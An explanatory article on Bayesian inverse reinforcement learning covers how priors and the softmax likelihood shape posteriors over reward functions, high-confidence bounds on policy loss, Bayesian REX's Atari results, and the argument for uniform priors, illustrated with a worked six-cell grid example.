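# Priors over reward functions in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and uniform priors in safety bounds

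## Learning a reward function from demonstrations with Bayes' rule

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person or machine wants from its recorded behaviour. These methods represent what the agent wants as a reward function, which gives each state of the world a number, and assume that the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. An analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions chosen before seeing any behaviour, and updates it on demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The updated distribution is called the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir set out the approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2007.

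Engineers turned to demonstrations because reward functions are hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane. They noted that they could both drive competently, but neither could confidently put numbers on that trade-off. According to Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application of this approach is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

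Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most real-world systems of this kind learn a single best estimate of the reward function. Learning a whole distribution is worth the extra work when somebody has to vouch for the result. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) imagine a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it with patients, the staff would want to know how badly it might perform by its demonstrators' standards, which nobody has written down.

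### A grid of six cells

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given only the current state and action, a discount factor, a rule for where the agent starts, and a reward function. A very small one is enough for this section.

In a simple example, a robot starts at the bottom left of a grid with two rows of three cells, and its goal is at the bottom right. The cell between them is red, and the top row is white. Each cell is a state, and each move to a neighbouring cell is an action. Moves always succeed here, though in the larger grids of Brown and Niekum a move goes in the intended direction only 70% of the time. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the run, white cells earn 0, and the red cell earns a number that an observer does not know. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward t steps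 in the future is multiplied by 0.9 to the power t.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its expected return, also called its value, is the discounted sum of rewards it collects, averaged over chance. Two routes from the start matter. The short route crosses the red cell and reaches the goal in two steps, and the detour runs along the top row and takes four. If red earns −0.5, the short route returns 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.81 × 1 = 0.36 and the detour returns 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so the detour is optimal.

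The optimal Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. At the start cell, it is 0.36 for "right" and 0.656 for "up", so a demonstrator who chooses "right" over "up" gives up 0.296 in expected return.

Only the colour of a cell affects its reward in this grid, and most work on the subject uses the same kind of simplification. Abbeel and Ng describe each state by a list of features φ(s), such as "is red" and "is the goal", and write the reward as a weighted sum, R(s) = w · φ(s). The numbers in w are the feature weights. It follows that the value of a policy π is a dot product too:

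value of π = w · μ(π)

Here μ(π) is the vector of expected feature counts, the expected discounted number of times the policy encounters each feature. The short route has counts of 0.9 for red and 0.81 for the goal; the detour has 0 and 0.656. Once these counts are known, we can compute the policy's value under any weights as a weighted sum, which helps when there are thousands of candidate reward functions to try. Finding the best policy for each candidate still requires planning again. The linear form is fairly flexible because a feature can be any function of the state, but it does require that someone has thought of the right features.

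### Why behaviour fits many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the reward function from demonstrations and the rest of the process. The problem is ill-posed because many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. In the grid, the short route is worth 0.81 + 0.9w for a red weight of w, and the detour is worth 0.656 whatever w is, so the detour is better for every red weight below −0.171. Someone who watches a flawless demonstrator take the detour learns only that the red weight is below this threshold, and weights of −0.2 and −200 fit equally well. Brown and Niekum designed one of their test tasks around the same ambiguity, with a single demonstration that shows red is worse than white but not how much worse.

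Ramachandran and Amir use an example with four states and a known policy to show that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In state s1, the expert's preferred action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. The expert may be trying to return to s1 because it has a high reward, but a high reward at s2 or at s3 would also explain the policy.

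Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour for several reasons, some more harmful than others. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so no behaviour can rule it out. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They regard both as mostly a matter of units. The serious problem is that two reward functions with really different consequences can both explain the observed behaviour. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter can remove this ambiguity by watching the same agent in several well-chosen environments. More data from one environment would not remove it, since, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress, the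 reward stays unidentified even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

Rawat and Rust describe a family of rewards that no observer of a single environment can tell apart. For any function h of the state, adding the discounted expected value of h at the next state to the reward and subtracting h at the present state leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The difference matters in an environment with different transition probabilities, where the old and new rewards can lead to different behaviour.

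Earlier algorithms resolved the ambiguity with a rule for picking one of the many reward functions that fit the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng partly avoided this ambiguity by matching the demonstrator's feature counts. A policy with the same feature counts earns the same return under any reward weights, so their algorithm can perform about as well as the demonstrator without recovering the true reward. The Bayesian approach keeps all the candidate reward functions and assigns each a probability.

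### Bayes' rule and the softmax likelihood

Write D for the demonstrations and R for a candidate reward function. Bayes' rule then reads

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

On the right, P(R) is the prior and P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrated actions if R were the true reward function. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of the products over all candidate reward functions turns them into probabilities.

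For the likelihood Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise return, does so imperfectly, and follows the same policy throughout. The probabilities of the separate actions then multiply. With Q(s, a) for the optimal Q-value of action a in state s under R, each of them is

P(a | s, R) = exp(c Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b open to the demonstrator in that state. This is the softmax function. Better actions are more probable, and a costly mistake is less probable than a cheap one.

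The confidence parameter c sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the best action. In the earlier grid with red at −0.5, "up" beats "right" by 0.296. At c = 0, the demonstrator picks either move with probability one half, whatever the rewards, so the observer learns nothing. At c = 5, the probability of "up" is 0.81. At c = 50, the probability of "right" is below one in a million, and as c grows without limit, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

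Choosing c is a judgement about the demonstrator, and a poor choice does damage. Brown and Niekum report that earlier researchers used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations, and they themselves used 100 where the demonstrations were perfect. They also tried a demonstrator who acted at random a fifth of the time. With c at 50 the inference overfitted, treating slips as deliberate choices, while values above 1 and up to 10 worked well. The number has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards, either: multiplying every reward by ten changes the likelihood exactly as multiplying c by ten would. Brown and Niekum settle the scale by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to one. (Other authors write alpha or beta for c, and some use its inverse.)

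The softmax models someone doing a task, but people may act differently when they are teaching it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) gave 59 people a grid with three possible goals and asked some to reach a stated goal and others to show a partner where it was. On the trials for two of the goals, those showing the goal took the path that better revealed it an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those just reaching it. A standard algorithm learned better from demonstrations meant to teach, so the mismatch can help the observer. Still, the likelihood contains assumptions that are separate from the prior.

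### One update by hand

Suppose an observer of the six-cell grid considers only three candidate weights for red: 0 (harmless), −0.5 (a nuisance) and −2 (a hazard). The observer sees a single action, "up" from the start cell, and assumes that c is 5. The Q-value of "up" is 0.656 under all three candidates, while the Q-value of "right" is 0.81, 0.36 and −0.99 respectively. Putting these values into the softmax gives the likelihoods in the table.

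| Candidate | Likelihood of "up" | Equal prior | Posterior | Unequal prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (0) | 0.317 | 1/3 | 14.9% | 0.6 | 35.6% |
| Nuisance (−0.5) | 0.815 | 1/3 | 38.2% | 0.3 | 45.7% |
| Hazard (−2) | 1.000 | 1/3 | 46.9% | 0.1 | 18.7% |

With equal prior weights, the posterior is the likelihoods rescaled to add up to one, so a likelihood of 0.317 becomes 0.317 / (0.317 + 0.815 + 1.000) = 14.9%. The hazard is the most probable of the three candidates. Ho and colleagues always weight their candidates equally.

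The unequal prior might belong to an observer who knows the building and has found that red flooring is usually just carpet. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior weight gives 0.190, 0.244 and 0.100, and dividing these by their sum, 0.534, gives the last column. The same action again makes the hazard more probable, nearly doubling its probability from 10% to just under 19%, but the nuisance is now the most probable of the three.

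The dependence on the prior is clearer when the demonstrator is flawless. As c goes to infinity, the likelihood of "up" goes to 0 for harmless red and to 1 for nuisance and hazard. Observing "up" then eliminates harmless red but leaves the ratio between the probabilities of nuisance and hazard the same as in the prior. This is a numerical example of the ill-posedness described earlier.

Real problems have a continuum of possible feature weights rather than three candidates, and the posterior seldom has a formula. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some reward function and repeatedly proposes a random change to it. It accepts or rejects each change with a probability that depends on the ratio of the posterior density at the new point to that at the old one. Because only this ratio is needed, the method avoids computing the difficult sum in the denominator of Bayes'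 rule. After many steps, the chain has visited reward functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, so the list of visited reward functions can be used to approximate the posterior.

The slow step is the planning needed to find the optimal Q-values for every proposed reward function. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) reduces this work by proposing Q-values and computing the rewards from them, which is much easier. The 2026 method of Bajgar and colleagues replaces sampling with a fitted approximation and is the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to train from raw pixels. It keeps the 2007 softmax likelihood, and its user still has to supply a prior.

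How much the prior matters depends on how the posterior is used. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward function under the posterior. In the grid, the average red weight is −1.13 for the first observer and −0.60 for the second. Both are well below −0.171, so both observers would send the robot by the detour despite their different priors. The priors matter more if the robot already takes the short route and someone wants to know how bad that could be. If red is a hazard, the short route's return is 1.65 below the best possible, a loss greater than the value of the goal itself. The first observer puts the probability that red is a hazard at 47% and the second at 19%, even though they saw the same demonstration, because their priors differ.

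Ramachandran and Amir offered several forms of prior to suit different tasks. Brown and Niekum used the posterior to bound how much a policy might lose. They assumed a uniform prior, with constant density over the allowed feature weights, and left the effect of other priors to future work. It is therefore still unclear which prior to use when the bound is meant to serve as a safety guarantee.

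## How a high-confidence bound on policy loss is computed

The hospital staff in the earlier example need an upper limit on their robot's policy loss. Brown and Niekum define this loss as the expected return of the best policy minus the expected return of the robot's policy, both under the demonstrator's true reward function. If the staff knew that reward function, they could find the loss by ordinary planning. Since they do not, Brown and Niekum compute the loss under several hundred reward functions drawn from the posterior and report a value near the high end of the results.

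The policy under evaluation can come from any source, such as the demonstrations, a different task, or an engineer's own rules. Brown and Niekum compare it with the best policy for each sampled reward function rather than with the demonstrator's behaviour, so a poor demonstrator does not lower the standard. The demonstration data can be scattered state-action pairs and need not include complete runs.

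### From posterior samples to a bound

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo.
2. For each one, find the best achievable return by planning, find the return of the policy under evaluation, and subtract. The result is the loss the policy would have if this sample were the true reward function.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
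4. Return the k-th loss in the sorted list.

The index k depends on two numbers that the user sets. The quantile level α picks out the Value at Risk. At α = 0.95, this is the loss that the policy exceeds with posterior probability of at most 5%. (It is unrelated to the confidence parameter c.) The other number, δ, is the chance the user will accept that the returned loss falls below that quantile through the luck of the draw. Brown and Niekum's formula is

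k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up and z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for δ = 0.05.

Suppose N = 500, α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05. The 475th smallest loss estimates the 95% quantile, since 475 is 95% of 500, but it will be too low about half the time. Each draw has a 95% chance of falling below the true quantile, so the number of draws below it follows a binomial distribution with mean 475 and standard deviation √(500 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 4.87. Adding 1.645 standard deviations to the mean and subtracting 0.5 gives 475 + 8.02 − 0.5 = 482.52, so the algorithm rounds up and returns the 483rd smallest loss.

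The formula approximates the binomial distribution with a normal distribution. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) uses the binomial itself. By its expression, the 483rd smallest of 500 losses lies above the quantile with probability 94.4%, and the 484th with probability 96.6%. The older formula picks the 483rd, so it falls slightly short of its nominal 95% confidence. This difference rarely matters. Having too few samples is a bigger problem, because even the largest of N sampled losses exceeds the quantile only with probability 1 − αᴺ. A bound at 95% confidence therefore needs at least 59 samples for α = 0.95 and 299 for α = 0.99.

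Suppose the robot in the six-cell grid already takes the short route across the red cell. Its loss is 0 if red is harmless, 0.30 if red is a nuisance and 1.65 if red is a hazard. For the observer who started with equal prior weights, 500 draws would contain about 75 losses of 0, 191 of 0.30 and 234 of 1.65. The 483rd smallest is 1.65, so the bound is 1.65. The observer who knew about the carpet gets the same bound, because that observer gives the hazard a posterior probability of 19%, still well over 5%.

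### What the two confidence levels cover

Brown and Niekum call their result a 95% confidence bound on the 0.95 Value at Risk. The 0.95 is the quantile level α, which concerns uncertainty about what the demonstrator wants. Users should set it according to how harmful a catastrophic failure would be to them. The 95% is the confidence level 1 − δ, which concerns the error from approximating the posterior with a finite number of samples.

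Drawing more samples can make the second kind of error, sampling error, as small as desired. With 500 samples, the algorithm picks the loss 96.6% of the way up the list. With 50,000, it picks the 47,580th loss, which is 95.2% of the way up, and the safety margin almost disappears because little sampling error remains. The extra samples add no information from new demonstrations. They only bring the result closer to the 0.95 quantile of the posterior, which will be wrong if the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

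A third observer of the grid shows how far the bound can fall below the true loss. This observer is nearly sure that red flooring is safe and assigns prior weights of 0.65 to harmless, 0.34 to nuisance and 0.01 to hazard. After the demonstrator moves "up", the posterior probability of hazard is 2%. About 10 of 500 draws then have a loss of 1.65. These come last in the sorted list, so the bound, which is the 483rd loss, is 0.30. If red is a hazard, the true loss is more than five times the bound, and taking a million draws would still give a bound of 0.30.

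The binomial argument behind the sampling guarantee requires independent draws, but each step of a Markov chain starts from the one before. In their grid experiments, Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th of the rest, which left about 495 samples. This spacing reduces the dependence between samples but does not remove it.

Value at Risk also ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. The third observer's bound would stay at 0.30 even if the hazard were 100 times as bad. Brown and Niekum chose this measure because it is well known and easy to compute from samples, but they note that others could replace it, such as conditional Value at Risk, which averages the loss over the worst cases. For the third observer, the average loss in the worst 5% of the posterior is about 0.84, so conditional Value at Risk does reflect a 2% chance of a hazard.

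### Why the weights need a fixed scale

Rescaling the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged but rescales the policy loss. Without a fixed scale, demonstrations could never limit the loss, because any sampled reward function could be scaled up to give an arbitrarily large loss while still fitting the same optimal behaviour. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to one. Their sampler satisfies this constraint by moving small amounts of weight between pairs of features, and their prior is uniform over the surface that the constraint defines.

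In the grid, normalisation changes the weights from −2 for red and 1 for the goal to −2/3 and 1/3, which reduces the short route's loss from 1.65 to 0.55. With a red weight of −200, the raw loss is 180 but the normalised loss is 0.89. The normalised loss stays below 0.9 however negative the red weight becomes, because 0.9 is the discounted number of times the short route enters a red cell.

Normalising makes losses finite and comparable, but it does not make them easy to read. A nurse could not say whether 0.55 is acceptable. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and one that picks actions at random:

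normalised loss = (best return − return of the policy) / (best return − return of the random policy)

A normalised loss of 0 is optimal, and a loss of 1 is no better than acting at random. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change this ratio, and in tasks without an end, neither does adding a constant to each reward. Users can then ask for a loss of at most 10%, for example. Trinh and colleagues used the bound as a stopping rule, in which the robot requests demonstrations until the Value at Risk of its normalised loss falls below the user's threshold. In small grid worlds with four features, the bounds came close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

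### Grid worlds and a highway

To test the algorithm, Brown and Niekum generated 200 random nine-by-nine grid worlds. Each cell had one of eight features, representing kinds of terrain whose rewards the robot has to infer. Runs could begin in any of nine cells spread across the grid. For each world, they drew the true feature weights from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior, so the prior was right in every trial. They then solved for the best policy and recorded 100-step demonstrations that followed it without error.

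They scored the bounds in two ways. The first was accuracy, the share of worlds in which the bound was above the true loss. A very high bound always passes this test, so they also measured how far each bound exceeded the true loss. No policy in these worlds can lose more than 10, because rewards differ by at most 1 per step and the discount factors sum to 10.

In the main experiment, Brown and Niekum evaluated the optimal policy for the most probable reward function. The bounds were highly accurate and became tight after a few demonstrations. They then evaluated policies from Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm. The 0.95 bound tightened from 0.94 with one demonstration to 0.25 with five and 0.13 with nine, and it was accurate in 98% of worlds. The 0.99 bound was a little looser, at 0.15 with nine demonstrations, and never failed. An earlier Hoeffding-style guarantee would need 23,146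 demonstrations to match the 0.95 bound from one demonstration.

Since a safety check has to work on bad policies too, they also tested the bounds on optimal policies altered by replacing the best action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With nine demonstrations, the bounds remained more than 95% accurate even for the most altered policies. With one demonstration, accuracy dropped as more actions were replaced, except for the very conservative 0.99 bound.

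Brown and Niekum's implementation departs from textbook Bayes' rule by deleting duplicate state-action pairs from the demonstrations. They did this because they found that the likelihood was sensitive to pairs that appeared much more often than others. If a demonstrator makes the same choice ten times in the same cell, that choice counts only once.

The driving experiment is closer to practical use because it has no known true reward function. A car travels faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and can stay in its lane or move left or right, including off the road. Five of the reward's six features indicate which lane the car is in, counting the two off-road strips as lanes, and the sixth indicates whether it is in a collision. Brown and Niekum supplied one 100-step demonstration in which the car changed lanes at random but never crashed or left the road. They then bounded the loss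 of three policies they had built by hand.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound on policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 |

The figures are averages over 20 repetitions. The bounds ranked the policies correctly, while a simpler worst-case bound based on feature counts ranked the safe driver last. The simpler bound got the order wrong because of how often each policy used each lane. The safe driver's preference for the right lane made its counts differ from the demonstration's, and collisions are too brief to add much to the counts. The ranking is good evidence that the posterior captured the importance of collisions from a single demonstration. It does not test the size of the bounds, and the gap between 0.85 and 1.09 is small for policies that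 differ by more than 13 collisions.

Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy. In their small task with white and red cells, they began with the best policy for the most likely reward function, which treated red as only slightly worse than white. They then tried changing the policy's action in each cell, kept the change that most reduced the 0.99 Value at Risk, and repeated this until no change reduced it further. The final policy avoided red cells because they might be much worse than white.

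### Preferences instead of actions

When Brown and Niekum presented the method in February 2018, they listed scalability as future work. It was hard to scale because it required planning for every proposed reward function. For an Atari video game, that means training a game-playing agent for more than ten hours to obtain one sample.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid the planning by changing the data. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation or Bayesian REX, learns from statements that one recorded run is better than another. If a reward function gives run i a total reward of R(i) and run j a total of R(j), the probability that someone prefers j is

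P(j preferred to i) = exp(βR(j)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to model comparisons. Like c, β represents how much to trust the preferences, and Brown and colleagues set it to 1. If two runs have total rewards of 2 and 3, the probability that the higher-scoring run is preferred is then 0.73. Calculating this probability only requires adding up the rewards along each recording, without Q-values or access to the game.

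Brown and colleagues trained a neural network on the demonstrations to guess the action between two frames, predict what follows, estimate how far apart in time two frames are, reconstruct the image and rank the demonstrations. They then froze the network and used its 64 outputs as features, leaving only the 64 feature weights for Bayesian inference. The computer adds up the features over each demonstration, stores the 64 totals as a vector and reuses it for every candidate reward function. With 12 demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, generating 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop.

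To evaluate a new policy, Brown and colleagues run it 100 times in the game and estimate its average feature totals. Multiplying these by every sampled weight vector gives a distribution over returns, and they report its 5th percentile as a lower bound on the policy's return. This differs from the earlier bound on policy loss, which would again require planning to find the best possible return under each sample. They also use δ differently, taking the 5% quantile of the posterior as their "95% confidence" bound with no added allowance for sampling error, though that error is small with nearly 10,000 retained samples.

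The experiment on the game Beam Rider compared a policy that never acts with four agents, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the real score.

| Policy | Predicted mean return | Predicted 5th percentile | True mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |

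The do-nothing policy has the highest predicted mean of the five. It survives for 99,994 steps, until the emulator stops, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the learned reward functions gave a small reward for each step of survival. The predicted mean is about 0.001 per step and the 5th percentile is about −0.016 per step. Small differences in the reward per step add up over 100,000 steps, and the low percentile exposes them. The whole posterior is useful here because an agent trained on the average reward could have learned to do nothing, and the lower bound would have revealed the problem.

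The 5th percentile does not always reveal a bad policy. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the posterior was wrongly confident in the do-nothing policy, giving it a predicted 5th percentile of 842.5, while four agents with real scores between 339 and 888 had 5th percentiles of 10.8 to 25.4. Adding one ranked recording of the do-nothing policy lowered its 5th percentile to −578.2, but someone first had to suspect that policy and record it.

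In Breakout, the error was in the opposite direction. A policy with a true score of 401 received a 5th percentile of −370.2, far below the do-nothing policy's 1.0. The best demonstration had scored only 32, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the data therefore could not rule out that hitting the upper layers of bricks was undesirable. After they added one ranked run from each of the two policies, the good policy's 5th percentile rose to 289.1 and the do-nothing policy's fell to −13.5.

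The bounds were less reliable for policies trained on the reward that Bayesian REX had learned. In a further Beam Rider test limited to 2,000 steps, an agent trained on the true score earned 2,135 points and had a 5th percentile of 19.5. An agent trained on the learned reward earned only 649 points but had a higher 5th percentile, 38.1. Training on the learned reward steers an agent toward whatever that reward overvalues, and if most of the posterior overvalues the same behavior, the 5th percentile will also be too high.

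### The prior behind the Atari bounds

Brown and colleagues describe their prior in an appendix, and it is not the uniform prior of the earlier algorithm. They fix the scale by requiring the squares of the weights to sum to one, which places the weight vectors on a sphere. They then give zero probability to any weights under which the worst-ranked demonstration has a negative return. This cuts the sphere in half, and the density is constant on the half that remains. (The printed formula has a slip: its condition asks for an exponential to be negative, which never happens, so taken literally it would exclude every reward function. The accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

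They added this restriction because they wanted reward functions that a game-playing agent could learn from. They argue that it only shifts the learned returns, which leaves the likelihood unchanged. The likelihood is unchanged if every run's return rises by the same amount, but not if each step earns a fixed bonus and runs differ in length. With 64 fixed features, the restriction discards weight vectors instead of shifting their returns. A lower bound on return depends on the absolute level of reward, so removing half of the sphere could affect the bound. The restriction is also unusual for a prior because it depends on one of the demonstrations, keeping only reward functions that give the worst demonstration a non-negative return.

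An earlier version of the method, in Brown and Niekum's *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), used a plain uniform prior and 65 features, with the absolute values of the weights summing to one. For doing nothing in Breakout, it gave a predicted mean of 6,256 and a 5th percentile of −134.9. The 2020 figures for that game are 41.2 and 1.0. The features, the normalisation and the length of the do-nothing run changed along with the prior, so the difference may not be due to the prior. Brown and Niekum also caution that the bounds are most useful for comparing policies with each other, because the scale of the true reward is unknown.

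Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the Markov chain explores the posterior quickly and the preferences are accurate, but they do not list any condition on the prior.

### Work since 2025

Most later work on these bounds keeps the basic method of 2018 and 2020 but changes how the samples arise or how the bound is used. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar guarantee to decide which demonstration to request next. They want a policy whose loss is at most ε with posterior probability of at least 1 − δ, or equivalently, one whose 1 − δ Value at Risk is at most ε. If the policy's action gives up less than ε(1 − γ) in every state, where γ is the discount factor, the total discounted loss stays below ε. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted loss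 of 0.5, each decision must give up less than 0.05. The method requests demonstrations from the starting states that should reveal most about which decisions break this limit.

Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed, the first such result for a demonstrator who makes mistakes. They also point out a weakness in an earlier scheme by Brown, Cui and Niekum, in which the learner asks for the right action in the state with the highest Value at Risk. A large loss from a starting state may be due to a bad choice many steps later, in which case asking about the starting state reveals little. Their 2025 guarantee applies to finite sets of states and a known confidence parameter. Its probability is a posterior probability, so it depends on the prior, as the older bounds do.

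Niekum has also worked on guarantees for language models that use no prior over reward functions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a cost model on human judgements of which answers are more harmful. They fine-tune a language model to be helpful at low cost, then run a safety test on prompts they had set aside. If an upper confidence limit on the average cost is above the threshold, the procedure returns no model. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, it never returned an unsafe model. But the cost model is a single estimate, and the trials use the same estimate to judge safety. The stated confidence accounts for random variation in the test prompts, much as δ accounts for random variation in the posterior draws, but it does not account for error in the learned cost.

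The newest sampler-free method, published by Bajgar and colleagues in August 2026, makes it feasible to use demonstrated actions again, instead of preferences, in larger tasks. They checked its posterior on 100 random 8×8 grids, with rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution and five short demonstrations each. Its 90% intervals contained a cell's true reward 90.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the reference, a slow Markov chain method, and 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. In a simulated lunar lander, choosing demonstrations by Value at Risk worked much better than choosing them at random.

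Bajgar and colleagues trained cautious policies to do well in the worst 10% of the posterior and scored them with the reference posterior, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 the optimal one. In those worst cases, policies trained with the slow method averaged 62.1, and policies trained with the new approximation averaged 49.7. They take this gap as a sign that the new method approximates the tail of the posterior less accurately than its mean. A Value at Risk bound is a point in that tail, so good average calibration is not enough to show that a bound computed this way would be accurate.

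## The case for a uniform prior

Someone who has to bound a robot's policy loss may know nothing about the demonstrator's reward function except how large its values can be. A prior that is flat over that range favours no reward function over another. The posterior is then the rescaled likelihood, so any preference in it comes from the demonstrations and the likelihood's assumptions about how demonstrators act, not from the designer's guess about the task. In the six-cell grid, the observer who gave the hazard a prior weight of 1% got a bound of 0.30, while the observer with equal prior weights got 1.65 from the same move. A designer keen to deploy the robot could lower the bound by choosing an optimistic prior, and requiring a flat prior prevents this. Two teams with the same demonstrations, features, range and likelihood would also get the same bound.

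The range still matters. Suppose the red weight has a uniform prior from −2 to 2, and a flawless demonstrator takes the detour. The posterior is then uniform from −2 to −0.171, and the 0.95 Value at Risk of the short route is 1.56. With a range of −1 to 1 it would be 0.71, so anyone who uses a uniform prior has to justify its range.

### Indifference and maximum entropy

Ramachandran and Amir recommend the uniform distribution to anyone who is "completely agnostic about the prior". Each state's reward is then equally likely to lie anywhere between −Rmax and Rmax. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) gives the same advice to users who know only the range. For those who do not want to specify a range, Ramachandran and Amir suggest trying an improper prior, which has the same density at every real number and so does not integrate to one. *Generalizing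 Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) rules out this prior for averaging policy loss, because the set of rewards that fit a given behaviour is unbounded and the average would be infinite.

The case for a uniform prior rests on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a more general rule, the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution with the greatest entropy among those consistent with what one knows. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how uncertain the distribution is. For the three candidate red weights, equal prior weights have an entropy of 1.58 bits, the highest possible. The prior of the observer who knew about the carpet has 1.30 bits, and the prior with 1% on the hazard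 has 1.00.

If only a reward's range is known, the maximum-entropy distribution is uniform, though for continuous quantities this depends on which quantity one chooses to measure. With more information, maximizing entropy can give a different distribution, such as a Gaussian when the mean and variance are known.

Ramachandran and Amir use maximum entropy more narrowly, to justify treating the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution, since any correlation between states would be extra information. They then apply this to Gaussian, Laplacian and Beta priors as well as to the uniform one, so their case for a uniform prior rests only on agnosticism. In their main experiment, they used a uniform prior on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, although they had drawn the true rewards from a Gaussian. Their estimates still came closer to the true rewards, and led to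 less policy loss, than those of an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. A uniform prior can evidently work for estimating rewards even when it is wrong, though the experiment did not involve bounds.

In this line of work, the uniform prior is a default that nobody has defended at length. Brown and Niekum make none of the arguments above. They assume a uniform prior, leave the alternatives for later, and list the freedom to put domain knowledge into the prior as an advantage of their method. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) also use a uniform prior in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and note that other priors could encode knowledge about the domain or the demonstrator.

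Other researchers use a flat prior for only some quantities. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a uniform prior on how altruistic an agent is, so that the inference can explore the whole spectrum, but Gaussian priors centred at zero on the rewards themselves. The paper justifies centring them at zero with what sounds like a safety argument, that where there is little information, assuming no reward is generally safer than assuming incentives in states the agent cannot reach.

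### What a flat prior makes easier

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves around a fine grid of reward vectors. At each step it picks a neighbouring vector at random and checks whether the current policy is still optimal there. If not, it updates the policy with a few rounds of planning until it is optimal. It then uses the ratio of the posterior densities at the two vectors to decide whether to move. A uniform prior cancels from this ratio, so the program needs only the likelihood and a check that the new vector is within range. This saves little code or computing time, because a Gaussian density takes one line of code and planning takes nearly all the time.

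The cancellation also means that the most probable reward function is the one under which the demonstrations are most likely. Users can then explain their point estimate without mentioning a prior, and Brown and Niekum call the resulting policy the "maximum likelihood policy". But a flat prior does not pull the estimate away from extreme values. In the six-cell grid, the move "up" becomes more likely as the red weight falls, so the most probable red weight is the lowest in the range.

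Drawing weights uniformly takes some care when their scale is fixed. Brown and Niekum used a three-step procedure to generate the true rewards for their test worlds, drawing uniformly from the weights whose absolute values sum to one.

1. For each feature, draw a number z uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert it to x = ln(2z) if z is below ½, and to x = −ln(2 − 2z) otherwise. The result follows the Laplace density exp(−|x|)/2.
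3. Divide every x by the sum of their absolute values.

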